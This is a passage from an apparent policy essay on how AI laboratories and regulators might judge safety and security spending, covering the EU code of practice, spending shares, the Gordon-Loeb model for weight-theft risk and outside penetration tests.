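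The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a required result but is vague about money. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to companies whose models pose "systemic risk" (roughly, risks large enough to affect society as a whole). According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, these companies should release a model only when all such risks are acceptable, and should give the people who manage them "appropriate resources".

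CSET notes that each company decides which level of risk is acceptable. The company has to set its criteria in advance, which stops it from relaxing them just before a release, but it can choose lenient ones from the start. "Appropriate" resources are also hard to define. A regulator could make the clause more useful by asking each company to list the requests its safety and security staff made in the past year and to explain which ones managers refused and why. At OpenAI, such a list would have included the Superalignment team's requests for compute. A company could discourage staff from making requests, so the regulator would also need to speak to staff.

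The companies currently do much of the checking themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three policies it compared expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or outsiders, which falls far short of giving an outsider the power to stop a release. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires outside review of its risk reports in certain circumstances. In February 2026 the company judged that its models did not yet require such review, but it was running trials anyway.

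Laboratories also change their rules under pressure. eWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had put its largest planned training run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards and rewrote its safety framework. It was right to do so after the Hugging Face breach, but the company both wrote the new standard and decided when it had met it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, written on OpenAI's behalf in September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules that depend on what a model can do. Such rules could give a regulator the final decision, provided it can hire people who understand the tests.

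### Using a share to raise questions

A spending share can still be useful even if it isn't a target. Suppose that a year ago the hypothetical laboratory spent $160 million on security, $10 billion on compute and $400 million on office IT. It now spends $200 million on security and $15 billion on compute, while office IT spending is unchanged. Security spending has fallen from 1.5% to 1.3% of all IT spending, including compute, but risen from 40% to 50% of office IT spending.

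By comparing the two shares, the board could see that the fall comes from the growth in compute and ask what protects the new computers. The fall is probably harmless if the computers are in an existing data centre behind the same controls, but if the laboratory rented them from three new cloud companies, copies of its weights may now be in three more places.

This only works if the definitions stay the same. When the laboratory moves a team into the security budget, it should recalculate previous years so that the transfer doesn't look like new spending. For safety research, it could publish a strict figure that leaves out work that also improves the product, and a broad figure that includes it. A rise in the broad figure alone would suggest that the laboratory had spent more on work with commercial value, or had relabelled existing work as safety research.

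Korean officials found errors in about half of the security disclosures they sampled, so an outside auditor should check a company's figures. Auditing a random sample of projects, like the one Dean and Larsen propose, would probably be enough to catch a laboratory that had relabelled a large part of its product testing.

The laboratory should also publish security's share next to evidence of results. It could report how many of the attacks by hired hackers succeeded, how long its monitoring took to detect a planted incident, and how many serious weaknesses were still open after a month. Anthropic's risk reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months, would be a natural place for this. Readers would have little reason to worry about a fall in security's share if the hired hackers also succeeded less often, but much more reason if they succeeded more often.

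Nobody's pay or licence should depend on the share of spending that goes to safety and security, because that would make the share a target and encourage organisations to relabel other spending to meet it. Publishing the share creates some of the same pressure, but less than a fine would, and readers are harder to mislead when they also have the results.

### What the laboratory's board would learn

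To apply the Gordon-Loeb model, the hypothetical laboratory's board might suppose that losing the weights would cost the company $5 billion, that the chance of a theft would be 50% without any security, and that the first $20 million of security spending would halve that chance. The best budget is then about $204 million, almost exactly what the laboratory spends.

That agreement means very little, because the best budget depends on how much spending it takes to halve the risk. If it took $200 million, the best budget would be $507 million, and if it took $2 million, $69 million. A CISO and a finance chief could each defend one of these assumptions, just as each can find a benchmark that suits them. If the theft also cost outsiders $45 billion, the best budget under the first assumption would be $687 million, although a loss of that size is close to the catastrophes that Gordon and Loeb exclude.

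| Method | What the board has to supply | What it would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the IANS averages | A denominator | $44 million, $138 million or $1.68 billion for security |
| Gordon-Loeb model | The loss, the risk and the effect of spending | $69 million to $507 million for security, depending on the effect |
| Jones's model | Nothing, since it covers the whole country | Society may need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year |
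| Required result | A list of attackers and an outside test | Which defences fail, and what it would cost to repair them |
| Share as a prompt | Fixed definitions and last year's figures | Compute has grown faster than security, so somebody should check the new computers |

For the weights, the board would learn most from a test. Suppose it hires a team to attack the laboratory as a well-funded criminal gang would, and the team reaches the weights in two of five attempts, both times through a contractor's account. The CISO estimates that restricting such accounts and monitoring them properly would cost $30 million. The board can approve $230 million, repeat the test and see whether the same route still works. If the team then fails five times, the defence may be good or the team may have been unlucky, so the board should hire a different team and test again the following year.

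The Gordon-Loeb model is more useful for common crimes such as invoice fraud, where the laboratory has records of past losses and can estimate what a new control would save. Safety research is the hardest case because there is no record of past catastrophes and no reliable test. The board can still ask each team which danger its work addresses, what it would do with another $50 million, and what result would persuade it to stop. The answers would not give the board an ideal budget, but they would help it choose between a project that needs money now and one that would only help the laboratory reach a percentage spending target.
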